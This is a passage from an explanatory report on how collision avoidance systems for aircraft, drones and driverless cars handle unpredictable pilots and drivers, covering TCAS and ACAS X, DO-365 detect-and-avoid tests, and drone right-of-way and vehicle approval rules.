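The fix took far longer to enter service than Waymo's school bus update, which took 12 days. European rules required version 7.1 on new aircraft from March 2012 and on all the airliners they covered from December 2015, more than 13 years after Überlingen.

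### How often pilots do something else

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used radar recordings from a year of flights over western and central Europe to examine 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Crews followed only 38% of advisories and ignored or flew opposite to 58%, according to *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski's article about the study. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34%.

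These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The stricter of the study's two methods checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds, but even the standard pilot needs 8.1 seconds to go from level flight to a descent of 1,500 feet per minute. An aircraft that was climbing at that rate would still be climbing slightly after eight seconds, even if its crew responded exactly as expected. Compliance was much better after 12 seconds, but crews still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly, which is more worrying because a slow start is less likely to explain it.

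Crews may fail to comply partly because they lack practice, though the study did not investigate the reasons. The recordings covered about nine million flight hours and 1,256 initial advisories, or about one every 7,200 hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every nine years. Airline pilots generally did better than cargo, military and business-jet pilots. The study also found that aircraft passed further apart when crews followed the advisory.

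Pilots sometimes have a good reason to disobey an advisory. In *Assessing Helicopter Pilots’ Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Performance*, Rorie, Smith and colleagues had six helicopter pilots each fly 60 encounters in a NASA simulator with an early version of ACAS Xr, a newer system. In four of the five conditions, the pilots did not fully comply in 11% to 18% of the encounters that produced advisories. In the fifth, they did not fully comply in 46%. The paper's abstract instead gives 10% to 18% and 40%.

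Non-compliance was highest when the helicopter was hovering and the software could tell pilots to descend close to the ground. Every pilot who disobeyed in that condition levelled off or climbed because of the terrain. During approaches to land, most non-compliance involved climbing or descending when told to level off. The pilots had some reason to do this, since levelling off often failed to create enough separation. The percentages are rough because only six pilots took part. The 11% figure, for example, comes from two cases.

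Better advisories can therefore improve compliance. Version 7.0 of TCAS sometimes issued the advisory "adjust vertical speed", and some crews increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. Version 7.1 replaced this with "level off". Airbus also offers a function that uses the autopilot and flight director (a display that shows pilots how to steer) to help crews follow advisories accurately. But neither change guarantees that the crew will comply, so the software still needs to choose advisories that work reasonably well if they don't.

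### Replacing the rules with a table

TCAS II uses rules that engineers wrote by hand. Rosenkrans reports in *ACAS X* (2014) that few people understand these rules well enough to change them safely. Since 2009, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded ACAS X, a family of systems intended to replace TCAS II. Its software looks up the expected penalty for each possible advisory in a table and chooses the advisory with the lowest. Engineers calculate the table in advance by treating the encounter as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities and penalties.

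Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (2011), set out an early version of the method. A state describes the aircraft's relative position and speeds, the current advisory and what the pilot is doing about it. For state s, action a and k seconds remaining, the expected cost is

J(k, s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × [lowest J(k − 1, s′, a′) over all actions a′].

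C is the immediate cost, and T is the probability that the next state will be s′. The sum covers every possible next state. The calculation starts at the moment of horizontal conflict, when the software can calculate whether the aircraft are also too close vertically, and works backwards one second at a time. Because the timing of that moment is uncertain, the software averages the costs over the possible times.

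The penalty is 1 for a near mid-air collision (NMAC), 0.01 for a first advisory or a reversal, and 0.009 for a strengthened advisory, such as a faster descent. Each second without an advisory earns a reward of one millionth. The system should issue an advisory only if it reduces the chance of an NMAC by more than one percentage point, if we ignore later changes to it. For example, an advisory that cuts the risk from 5% to 3% lowers the expected penalty from 0.05 to 0.04 (0.03 for the remaining risk plus 0.01 for the advisory).

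The designers chose these penalties, which treat 100 advisories as being as bad as one NMAC. One reason to penalize advisories is that crews may stop trusting a system that keeps interrupting them unnecessarily, and more than 80% of TCAS II alerts occur when the aircraft are safely separated, according to Rosenkrans.

### A pilot who might not respond

In the paper's probabilistic models, a pilot has a one in six chance each second of starting to respond to the first advisory. The average delay is five seconds, the same as for the standard pilot, but about 16% of pilots have still not responded after ten chances. If the advisory changes, the chance of responding to the new one is one in four each second, for an average delay of three seconds.

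In the simpler model, a pilot who does not respond to the change ignores all advisories. In the other model, such a pilot keeps following the old advisory if they were already following it, with a three in four chance of continuing in each further second.

The software can't observe the pilot's intentions, so it estimates them from the aircraft's vertical speed using Bayes' rule, as Fisac and colleagues did for a drone near a walking person. Suppose the model gives a one in six chance that the pilot has started to descend, but the vertical speed has not changed. If an unchanged speed is ten times as likely when the pilot is not responding as when they are, the chance that they are responding falls to about 2%. The software then averages the penalty for each advisory over the possible pilot responses.

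In the paper's example, the expected costs 19 seconds into the encounter are 0.044 for telling the pilot to descend, 0.046 for giving no advisory and 0.055 for telling the pilot to climb. The software therefore tells the pilot to descend. The expected cost of giving no advisory is only 0.002 higher because the software could still issue one a second later.

Two seconds later, the new software strengthens the advisory because it has correctly estimated that the pilot has not started to descend. The simulated pilot responds three seconds after that, and the aircraft pass 441 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS issues its first advisory six seconds later than the new software does, and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) follows. However, the new software was slow to detect compliance, taking ten seconds from the start of the pilot's response to reach 95% confidence.

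### Why persistence calls for earlier reversals

Suppose a collision avoidance system tells the pilot of a level aircraft to descend, then orders a climb because the other aircraft turns out to be below. If the pilot ignores all advisories, the aircraft stays roughly level. If the pilot has just begun to descend when the climb order comes, and keeps descending for three seconds before responding, the aircraft sinks about 63 feet and takes about nine seconds to regain its original altitude.

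Software that accounts for this has to order the climb while there is still time to recover. In the paper's charts, reversal is therefore the best action over a larger range of altitudes and times for the persistent pilot. This follows from the probabilities in the pilot model, so the designers did not need to write a special rule for it.

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tested software based on each model in half a million simulated encounters. The table gives NMACs per 100,000 encounters.

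| Simulated pilot | Software expecting a fixed response | Software expecting pilots to ignore changes | Software expecting pilots to persist | TCAS II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds in a fixed way | 5.8 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| May ignore a changed advisory | 14.0 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 26.9 |
| May persist with the old advisory | 9.3 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 20.6 |

The software designed for a fixed response did best when pilots responded that way, but its near mid-air collision (NMAC) rate rose by 142%, from 5.8 to 14.0, when they might ignore a changed advisory. The two versions designed for uncertain pilots stayed between 5.9 and 7.9 in every test. Designing for unreliable pilots made little difference to the rate when pilots were reliable. The standard errors averaged about 10% of the estimates, so the difference between 5.8 and 5.9 is within the error, but the rise to 14.0 is too large to dismiss.

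All three versions also issued advisories in only 12% to 13% of encounters, compared with 48% for TCAS II. But they strengthened advisories more often, in about 4% to 6% of encounters compared with just over 1%.

The simulations used perfect sensors and gave the other aircraft no avoidance system, so they did not test coordination. Neither pilot model includes a pilot who deliberately goes the opposite way to the first advisory, as the Tupolev's crew did. The software would detect the wrong movement from the aircraft's vertical speed, but it could still mispredict what the pilot would do next. In both models, the pilot is also equally likely to follow every advisory, whereas the helicopter pilots were much less willing to descend near the ground.

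Later tests of ACAS X itself showed smaller gains. Rosenkrans reports that in 2014 its rate of near mid-air collisions in simulation was 40% to 60% of TCAS II's, and it issued 30% to 40% fewer advisories.

### When the other aircraft changes altitude

The pilot of the other aircraft can be just as unpredictable. In 84% of the European encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski studied, only one aircraft received an advisory. The other crew had no avoidance instruction to follow and might have climbed or descended for reasons of their own.

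The 2011 software allows for this by modeling the intruder's vertical accelerations as random, with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. If these are independent from one second to the next, an intruder that starts level will typically be within about 155 feet of its original altitude after 20 seconds. If its crew begins a normal climb after five seconds, it will be about 340 feet higher by then. Under the model, a climb that large has only about a 1.5% chance, because random upward and downward accelerations mostly cancel out, whereas a pilot who has decided to climb keeps climbing.

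The software updates its estimates every second, so it can respond once the climb begins. In tests with more realistic movements, the simulated intruders changed their vertical speed, airspeed and rate of turn according to an encounter model fitted to nine months of radar data, and the new software still had fewer NMACs than TCAS II. As with robotaxi crash totals, though, a good average could hide poor performance against a rare, abrupt manoeuvre.

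### Where ACAS X stands

ACAS X is the name for several collision avoidance systems, including ACAS Xa for airliners. A European Union rule (2025) lets airliners carry ACAS Xa instead of TCAS II version 7.1, but nobody had deployed it in Europe by June 2026, according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026). The manufacturer ACSS told AIN that it did not expect ACAS Xa to be in use until 2035 to 2040, because the US requires it only on entirely new aircraft designs.

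| System | Intended aircraft | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Airliners and other large aircraft | Approved in Europe in March 2025 but not deployed by June 2026 |
| ACAS Xo | Aircraft on special operations, such as close parallel approaches | Approved in Europe with ACAS Xa |
| ACAS Xu | Larger uncrewed aircraft | Standard published in 2020; ACSS plans certification in 2027 |
| ACAS sXu | Small uncrewed aircraft | Standard published in 2022 |
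| ACAS Xr | Helicopters and similar aircraft | ACSS plans certification around 2029 |
| ACAS Xp | Light aircraft | Possible future system |

The US Congress may speed this up. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington at an altitude too low for TCAS to issue resolution advisories, killing 67 people. The NTSB has since recommended fitting ACAS X to new and existing aircraft that must carry TCAS, and studying whether it could safely give advisories at lower altitudes. Walsh (2026) reports in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* that congressional leaders agreed on 7 December 2026 on a bill that would make the FAA draw up a plan for advancing ACAS X. Both chambers still have to pass it. The bill's firmer deadline, the end of 2031, is for equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcast positions, which would help pilots notice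 nearby traffic sooner but would not give them instructions for avoiding it.

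## How must a drone behave when a crewed aircraft does something unexpected?

A drone's detect and avoid (DAA) system starts earlier than TCAS, the last-resort collision avoidance system on crewed aircraft, because it also has to replace a crew's lookout. It alerts a remote pilot, who may take almost 20 seconds to respond, and it usually predicts that the other aircraft will fly straight on. For both reasons, it performs worst when the other aircraft turns late.

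### Staying well clear, then avoiding a collision

*Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems* (Stroeve and Kroon, 2025) describes two layers of protection. In the first, the software shows the remote pilot which headings and altitudes would bring the drone too close to the intruder, and the pilot chooses a different one. The aim is to stay well clear, so that a collision never becomes likely. If that fails, the second layer issues a resolution advisory, as TCAS does, and the autopilot may carry it out if the pilot does not respond. Two aircraft can coordinate their resolution advisories, but not their maneuvers in the first layer.

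The main standard is DO-365, which the American standards body RTCA first published in 2017. It covers drones heavier than 55 pounds (25 kg), while ASTM F3442 covers many smaller ones. Wang, Wu and Monk list DO-365's definitions of well clear for aircraft that are not near an airport in *Detect-and-Avoid Maneuver Planning*. The limits depend on whether the intruder is cooperative, meaning it has a working transponder.

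| Intruder | Horizontal miss distance | Time | Altitude difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 4,000 feet | 35 seconds | 450 feet |
| Non-cooperative | 2,200 feet | 0 seconds | 450 feet |

The drone is no longer well clear when all three measures are within their limits at once. The miss distance is how close the aircraft would come horizontally if both flew straight on. The time is

τ = (r² − D²) ÷ (r × c),

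where r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, c is their closing speed and D is the limit on miss distance. It counts as zero once the aircraft are closer than D.

Suppose a drone and an aeroplane approach head-on at the same altitude, each at 100 knots. If the aeroplane is cooperative, they stop being well clear when they are about 13,000 feet (4 km) apart, 39 seconds before they would collide. If it is non-cooperative, they remain well clear until they are 2,200 feet apart, less than 7 seconds before they would collide.

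RTCA's limits let drones leave less room around non-cooperative aircraft, which lack a working transponder and are harder to detect, than around cooperative ones. Chen, Gill and colleagues explain in *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft* that RTCA made the cooperative limits large so that drones would rarely set off TCAS advisories in other aircraft. Non-cooperative aircraft cannot receive these advisories, so the extra room is unnecessary. In a million simulated encounters between slower drones and non-cooperative aircraft, the larger limits were no better at preventing near mid-air collisions (NMACs). RTCA's committee chose the smaller limits partly because they suit drones with short-range sensors.

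DO-365 has three alert levels. The times in the table come from *Analysis of DAA Alerting and Guidance using reconstructed trajectories*, by Theunissen, Schlössels and colleagues.

| Alert | When it appears | What the remote pilot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Mainly when the intruder is 450 to 700 feet above or below | Stay at the same altitude |
| Corrective | About 75 seconds before the drone would stop being well clear | Assess the threat and agree a manoeuvre with air traffic control |
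| Warning | About 25 seconds before | Manoeuvre immediately |

Remote pilots use much of this time. Chen and colleagues use average delays from simulator studies of 5 seconds to understand an alert and choose a manoeuvre, 11 seconds to agree it with a controller and 3 seconds to send the command. A drone therefore starts to turn about 19 seconds after a corrective alert. After a warning, the pilot can act without first consulting the controller, which cuts the delay to 8 seconds and leaves 17 seconds for the turn to take effect.

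### What the guidance shows when the intruder turns

NASA's DAIDALUS software is the reference implementation of DO-365. At each time step, it extends the intruder's current path in a straight line and tests which of the drone's possible headings, speeds, climb rates and altitudes would bring the two aircraft too close. The display marks the unsafe ranges as coloured bands. According to NASA, the software does not store aircraft's past positions. It can respond to an intruder's new direction but does not predict that a turn will continue.

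Suppose a drone is flying north at 100 knots. An aeroplane at the same altitude is flying south at the same speed, and is on course to pass 4,000 feet to the drone's right in 40 seconds. The aeroplane then begins an ordinary turn towards the drone's path, at 3 degrees per second. The table gives the straight-line forecast every five seconds and the smallest turn that would keep the aircraft 3,342 feet apart. NASA's software uses this distance instead of 2,200 feet to allow for sensor errors and intruding aircraft that turn.

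| Seconds since the aeroplane began turning | Forecast miss distance | Smallest turn that clears it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 feet | None needed |
| 5 | 2,300 feet | 10° left |
| 10 | 800 feet | 28° left |
| 15 | 500 feet | 36° right |
| 20 | 1,600 feet | 28° right |

The best direction to turn reverses because the aeroplane was going to pass on the drone's right but will now cross in front of it. If the pilot chooses a 28-degree left turn at 10 seconds, the drone will be about halfway through the turn at 20 seconds. If the aeroplane stops turning then, the two aircraft will pass about 270 feet apart. They would have passed 1,600 feet apart if the drone had flown straight on, so following the guidance correctly makes the encounter much more dangerous.

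Chen and colleagues examined a few simulated encounters that ended in NMACs and found a similar pattern. The intruder manoeuvred close to the drone, and the bands spread until no heading was clear. The software then switched to recovery guidance, which marks the headings that would best restore separation. But the recommended direction changed several times while the drone was turning, and the pilot's delay meant the drone sometimes turned toward headings that were no longer safe.

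Most of the remaining risk in those simulations came from encounters in which one of the aircraft had a planned manoeuvre in the 30 seconds before closest approach. None of the definitions of "well clear" could prevent this risk, because a larger margin gives earlier warning of an aircraft on a steady collision course but not of a turn that hasn't begun.

The software could instead check each proposed turn against a few likely intruder manoeuvres, such as carrying on with a turn or levelling out. In the example, this would have shown that turning left was safe only if the aeroplane stopped turning soon. Allowing for every turn the intruder might make, as the set-based planners for cars do, would be less practical. An aeroplane at 100 knots can be anywhere within about 10,000 feet of its present position a minute later, so the bands would often cover every heading.

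### NASA's Flight Test 6

In 2019 NASA tested such encounters with real aircraft. In *Detect-and-Avoid*, Wang and Wu (2020) analysed flights in which a TigerShark drone met a crewed aircraft in restricted airspace in California. The crewed aircraft approached head-on, crossed, climbed, descended or turned towards the drone, and remote pilots had to change heading to avoid it. For safety, the planned paths kept the aircraft at least 500 feet apart vertically or 0.3 nautical miles horizontally.

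The drone's small radar could not track the intruders consistently, so the team used the positions that the intruders broadcast instead. To imitate a working radar, they hid these positions until the aircraft were within 2, 2.5 or 3.5 nautical miles of each other.

Wang and Wu counted a manoeuvre as effective if the alert had ended by the time the drone finished turning. They excluded encounters with data problems, which left 66.

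| Outcome | Encounters |
|---|---|
| Manoeuvre was effective | 36 |
| Pilot acted so late that only recovery guidance was left | 6 |
| Pilot's chosen heading was inside the unsafe bands | 14 |
| Intruder, wind or drone's turn differed from the prediction | 9 |
| Autopilot misread a heading as a course over the ground | 1 |

Manoeuvres that began before the recovery stage worked in 36 of 60 encounters, a poor rate for pilots who knew that an intruder was coming. An ineffective manoeuvre left an alert active but did not necessarily bring the aircraft dangerously close. The paper gives the number of effective manoeuvres as 34 in one place, but only 36 is consistent with its total of 66.

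Wang and Wu name pilots' decisions and changes in the intruder's velocity as the leading causes of failure. The intruder's velocity changed in five of the nine encounters with prediction errors and in six of the 14 in which the pilot chose an unsafe heading, so it played a part in 11 of the 24 ineffective manoeuvres. In one case, a right turn seemed safe until the intruder's continuing turn made it unsafe. However, Wang and Wu count any velocity change of 10 knots or more, which a 100-knot aircraft reaches by turning just 6 degrees, so some of the 11 changes may have been too small to matter.

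The pilots may also have made fewer bad decisions than the figures indicate. Wang and Wu checked each chosen heading against the bands when the drone began to turn, which could be a few seconds after the pilot sent the command. If the bands moved in between, a heading that was safe when the pilot chose it could count as a bad decision.

Manoeuvres worked more often when pilots turned well past the edge of the unsafe band. Wang and Wu suggest adding a margin to the smallest turn that the software recommends, but a margin made no difference when Chen and colleagues added one in simulation. The simulated drones had perfect sensors, whereas the real one faced changing wind and often turned more slowly than the software assumed. A margin probably helps with small errors like these, but it would not help a pilot who turns left if the intruder's next move makes it safer to turn right.

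Detecting the intruder earlier also seemed to help. About 70% of manoeuvres were effective when the drone could detect aircraft at 3.5 nautical miles, compared with about 50% at the shorter ranges. With so few encounters, chance could explain the gap, but there is good reason to expect one because earlier detection gives the pilot more time. If two aircraft are closing at 200 knots, the pilot has 56 seconds before the drone stops being well clear of a non-cooperative aircraft detected at 3.5 nautical miles, and 29 seconds if it is detected at 2. The usual 19-second delay reduces these times to 37 and 10 seconds.

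### Eight collisions and near-collisions replayed

Theunissen and colleagues reconstructed eight real encounters, all between crewed aircraft, and calculated what a DO-365 display would have shown in each cockpit.

| Encounter | What happened | Bands visible before the manoeuvre | Warning before closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front Royal, 1972 | Steady converging courses | Not applicable | 60 s |
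| Lelystad, 2015 | Steady converging courses | Not applicable | 60 s |
| Memphis, 1978 | Business jet and Cessna corrected their courses while crossing | 73 s (jet), over 45 s (Cessna) | 40 s |
| Etten-Leur, 1999 | F-16 fighter turned left into a light aircraft | 90 s | Under 15 s |
| Moncks Corner, 2015 | F-16 turned left into a light aircraft | 83 s | Under 15 s |
| San Diego, 2015 | Business jet turned right into a light aircraft | 15 s | Under 15 s |
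| Greenwood, 1992 | Aircraft turned right and climbed into another | 9 s | Under 35 s |
| Hudson River, 2009 | Helicopter turned and climbed into an aeroplane | None | Under 30 s |

At Front Royal and Lelystad, a corrective alert more than 100 seconds beforehand would probably have prevented the near-collisions. Theunissen and colleagues think the display would also probably have prevented the collisions at Memphis, Etten-Leur, Moncks Corner and San Diego. A coloured band on the display would have shown each pilot who turned that the turn was unsafe. At Greenwood and over the Hudson, the display would have been much less useful because it tests turns and climbs separately, and those aircraft did both at once.

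Six out of eight is encouraging, although no pilots took part and a busy pilot might not look at the display before turning. The result is less encouraging for a drone, because the bands mainly help the pilot who is about to turn. If a crewed aircraft turns into a drone, the drone is in the same position as the light aircraft at Etten-Leur, Moncks Corner and San Diego. Those aircraft were flying steadily, and their displays would have shown nothing until a warning appeared less than 15 seconds before the collision. After an 8-second delay, a remote pilot would have less than 7 seconds to move the drone out of the way.

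This is a strong argument for letting the drone carry out last-moment manoeuvres automatically. It also supports putting traffic displays in crewed aircraft, so that pilots could avoid turning towards a drone.

### Can planned routes improve the guidance?

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for larger drones, handles both layers. It replaces DO-365's warning alert with resolution advisories. For the first layer, it uses tables calculated in advance with a Markov decision process to estimate which headings would raise the risk of a collision, and marks those headings on a compass display in 15-degree segments.

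These bands show the pilot what to avoid now, but not how to get past the intruder. Stroeve and Kroon simulated a drone whose pilot always turned to the nearest safe heading and went back towards the original course as soon as the bands allowed. This recreated the conflict, so the drone turned away again, a cycle the researchers call a livelock. In one encounter, the drone was still weaving alongside the other aircraft when the simulation ended, and had added 15.5 km to its journey.

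Their alternative uses planned routes. When the software predicts a conflict, the aircraft share their routes and a central planner, which can be on board one of them, searches for new ones. The planner builds each path in ten-second steps, going straight or turning 20 degrees left or right at each step, and looks for the path with the lowest combined score for distance and collision risk. It plans first for the aircraft without priority, so that this aircraft does most of the manoeuvring. In the encounter that caused the livelock, the new route passed behind the other aircraft and added 1.8 km.

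Stroeve and Kroon ran each system 8,000 times on eight types of encounter, with sensor errors, varying pilot delays or both.

| | ACAS Xu | Planned routes |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the aircraft did not stay well clear | 24.7% | 0% |
| Runs with a near mid-air collision | 0.15% | 0% |
| Average extra distance, both aircraft combined | 8.5 km | 0.9 km |

Pilot delay had a large effect on ACAS Xu's performance. With sensor errors and only one aircraft avoiding the other, the drone failed to stay well clear in 27% of runs with a one-second delay and 51% with a 12-second delay.

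These results are partly due to the simulated pilot. In earlier tests with human pilots, nobody got into a livelock, although some returned to their route too soon. Wang and colleagues calculated that turning towards the side the intruder was coming from, and so usually passing behind it, was more efficient in most of their 126 simulated encounters. Pilots in earlier simulator studies made about three-quarters of their turns in that direction. A pilot with some experience would probably break out of the weaving pattern.

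Remote pilots seem to prefer the routes. In *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026), nine remote pilots watched videos of both systems; eight preferred the routes and one had no preference. But the videos showed only two types of encounter, in which the routes worked well and the bands worked badly, and the pilots could not fly the drone themselves.

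A more serious limitation is that both simulated aircraft were drones, and the intruder either kept to its planned route or followed the new one. A pilot on a sightseeing flight may have no fixed route to share, and a pilot who does share one may leave it. The software replans when an aircraft strays too far from its route, but the published simulations do not include a pilot who changes their mind. Sharing routes should reduce the number of surprises, but the drone still needs the second layer to handle the rest.

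### Who has to give way?

All these systems try to prevent a collision whoever has priority. Existing US rules make small drones give way to crewed aircraft, so the drone is expected to defer. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed changing this for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight, mostly at low altitude. Under the proposed rules, known as Part 108, these drones would have presumptive right of way over crewed aircraft. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) lists four exceptions. The drone would have to give way if the crewed aircraft was:

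- broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out, a system that transmits an aircraft's location, or through an approved alternative device
- in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busier airports
- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated kind.

The change would therefore mainly affect aircraft that do not broadcast their position, flying low over less populated areas.

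The argument for having all crewed aircraft broadcast their position is that silent aircraft are expensive to detect. A drone with a cheap receiver can pick up a broadcasting aircraft more than 10 nautical miles away. To find a silent one, it needs radar, cameras or microphones, and the small radar in Flight Test 6 could not track aircraft reliably even in a planned test. It may make more sense for a few silent aircraft to carry transmitters than for every drone to carry heavy sensors. Broadcasting would also help crewed aircraft avoid each other. Cheaper drone flights could bring considerable benefits. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) points to emergency response, infrastructure inspection and deliveries.

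The argument against it is that pilots cannot give way to a drone they cannot see. Suppose a drone 1.5 metres across and a light aeroplane approach head-on at a combined 150 knots. Ten seconds before they meet, the drone is about 770 metres away and looks about a fifth as wide as the full Moon. Because the two are on a collision course, the drone also stays in the same place in the windscreen. A pilot might easily miss it against trees or fields.

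This objection is very hard to answer. A right-of-way rule can prevent a collision only if the aircraft that must give way can detect the other. The FAA's proposal would require drones to detect silent aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. Elsewhere, a drone might be unable to detect a silent aeroplane, and the aeroplane's pilot might have no realistic chance of seeing the drone. The rule would establish who was at fault, but the two aircraft would depend on luck to miss each other. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for cars faces the same objection.

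A broken transmitter creates a similar problem. The pilot expects drones to keep away, unaware that the aircraft has stopped broadcasting and lost its priority. The FAA has asked whether the alternative devices can alert users to a failure. A drone that detects an aircraft that isn't broadcasting should avoid it even if the drone has right of way, because a short detour is far less harmful than a collision.

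The FAA received about 3,100 comments on the proposal, and more than half discussed right of way. Some commenters said that rules that vary by area would confuse pilots. Numerous others raised practical problems with making crewed aircraft yield. Another group objected to the cost of detecting aircraft that aren't transmitting and said the technology was unproven. Many supported wider use of transmitters, and some thought the only workable solution was to require them at low altitude. Cheap portable devices drew a lot of interest. A smaller group opposed new equipment for crewed aircraft and wanted drone operators to bear more of the cost.

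The FAA does not give numbers for most of these groups, and commenters are not a representative sample. But their comments suggest a better solution than the FAA's proposal, which is to put a transmitter on every low-flying aircraft so that drones could give way to all of them. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but decided against it because of the cost and burden. Cheap portable devices would weaken that objection, so in January 2026 the FAA reopened comments for two weeks to ask which devices were available.

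The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2021/666 already requires crewed aircraft that air traffic control isn't handling to make themselves electronically visible in U-space, which is airspace a country has set aside for managed drone traffic. Drone operators there receive information about nearby traffic and have to act on it to avoid collisions. The American proposal would instead let pilots choose not to broadcast, but they would lose their priority if they didn't.

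The White House began reviewing the final American rule on 10 July 2026 and had not finished by 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The law required the FAA to issue the rule by 7 December. Ryan also reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

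## How is a driverless car's response to unpredictable people approved?

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a government authority has to approve a new type of car before its maker can sell it. In the United States, the maker certifies that the car meets federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if the car later proves dangerous. No federal standard yet covers how well software drives, so a company can certify a robotaxi without showing any federal official how it responds to a pedestrian who turns back. States can add their own checks, as California does with permits.

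### Approval before sale, or recall afterwards

UN Regulation 185 on automated driving, which the vehicle forum adopted in June 2026, is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had predicted a wait of about one month. The agreement has 62 members, so 13 would have to object to block the regulation. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that the members that took part in the June vote were unanimous. Once one member has approved a car, its maker can sell it without further checks in the other members that apply the regulation.

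An approved system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The maker has to argue this in a safety case, using structured reasoning backed by evidence. At a meeting summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after launch than on tests with a pass mark.

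The European Union has had its own approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. They initially allowed only up to 1,500 cars of each type a year, and DG GROW, the European Commission's industry department, has set out plans to gradually allow more.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. They must judge this against a statement of safety principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A named company is then responsible for how the car drives, and ministers can suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The government asked for evidence on the principles in summer 2025 and was aiming to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

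American regulators are planning a driving standard too. The Office of Management and Budget's federal rulemaking agenda lists a rule on ADS performance at its earliest stage, with a first request for comments due in October 2026. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends. The US also helped write a parallel UN text under a 1998 agreement, but each country decides how much of it to adopt, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

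Morrison wants objective tests, so that a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether its car complies. Companies would find it hard to dispute a failed test, but they could tune a car to pass a published one. A safety case can cover far more kinds of behaviour, but its quality depends on the people who write it and the officials who question it. Those officials may lack clear instructions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain pointed out in September 2026 that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision.

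Another weakness of approval before sale is that software changes afterwards. An update introduced Waymo's school bus fault, so an authority that had approved the original car would have missed the fault unless it also examined the update. Authorities can require approval of significant changes, but developers change learned driving models often. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed auditing how companies manage their AI instead, partly to avoid approving every new version of a model. This would save time, but an audit of procedures could easily miss a fault like the school bus one.

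The other weakness is that a new car has no crash record. The EU rules give a guideline of no more than one death per 10 million hours of driving. To show this with 95% confidence from driving alone, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, at an assumed average of 20 mph, come to about 14 million hours. An authority that has to decide before launch therefore needs some other test of how the car responds to people.

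### Turning a surprise into a test

The clearest example is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), an older and narrower rule on automated lane keeping. It covers cars that drive themselves at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, with a driver ready to take over. Other drivers may cut in front of the car, so the regulation specifies which cut-ins it must handle without crashing.

The car has to avoid a collision if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is more than

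v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second and 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared. The time is measured at the moment when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane line. Two conditions apply. The other vehicle must keep to a steady speed, slower than the automated car's, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that moment.

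The formula describes a car that takes 0.35 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared until it matches the other vehicle's speed. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the car closes 3.5 metres before it brakes and another 8.3 metres while braking, so the limit is a gap of 11.8 metres, or 0.35 + 0.83 = 1.18 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the limit is 40 metres, or 2.02 seconds.

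Suppose the driver cuts in later, with 0.8 seconds left and a gap of 8 metres. The same response leaves 4.5 metres for braking, which reduces the closing speed from 36 km/h to about 24 km/h before the car hits the other vehicle. The formula does not require the car to avoid this collision, but the car must still brake as hard as necessary. It may not switch itself off or unreasonably change its strategy because the situation is outside the formula. It must also do at least as well as a competent and careful human could, and avoid any collision that it can safely avoid.

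The visibility condition excludes some of the most surprising cut-ins. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.9 metres wide has to move about 1.1 metres sideways from the centre to reach the measuring point. If it moves sideways faster than about 1.5 metres per second, it gets there in less than 0.72 seconds and the formula no longer applies. The driverless car then has to meet only the general requirements, which are much harder to test.

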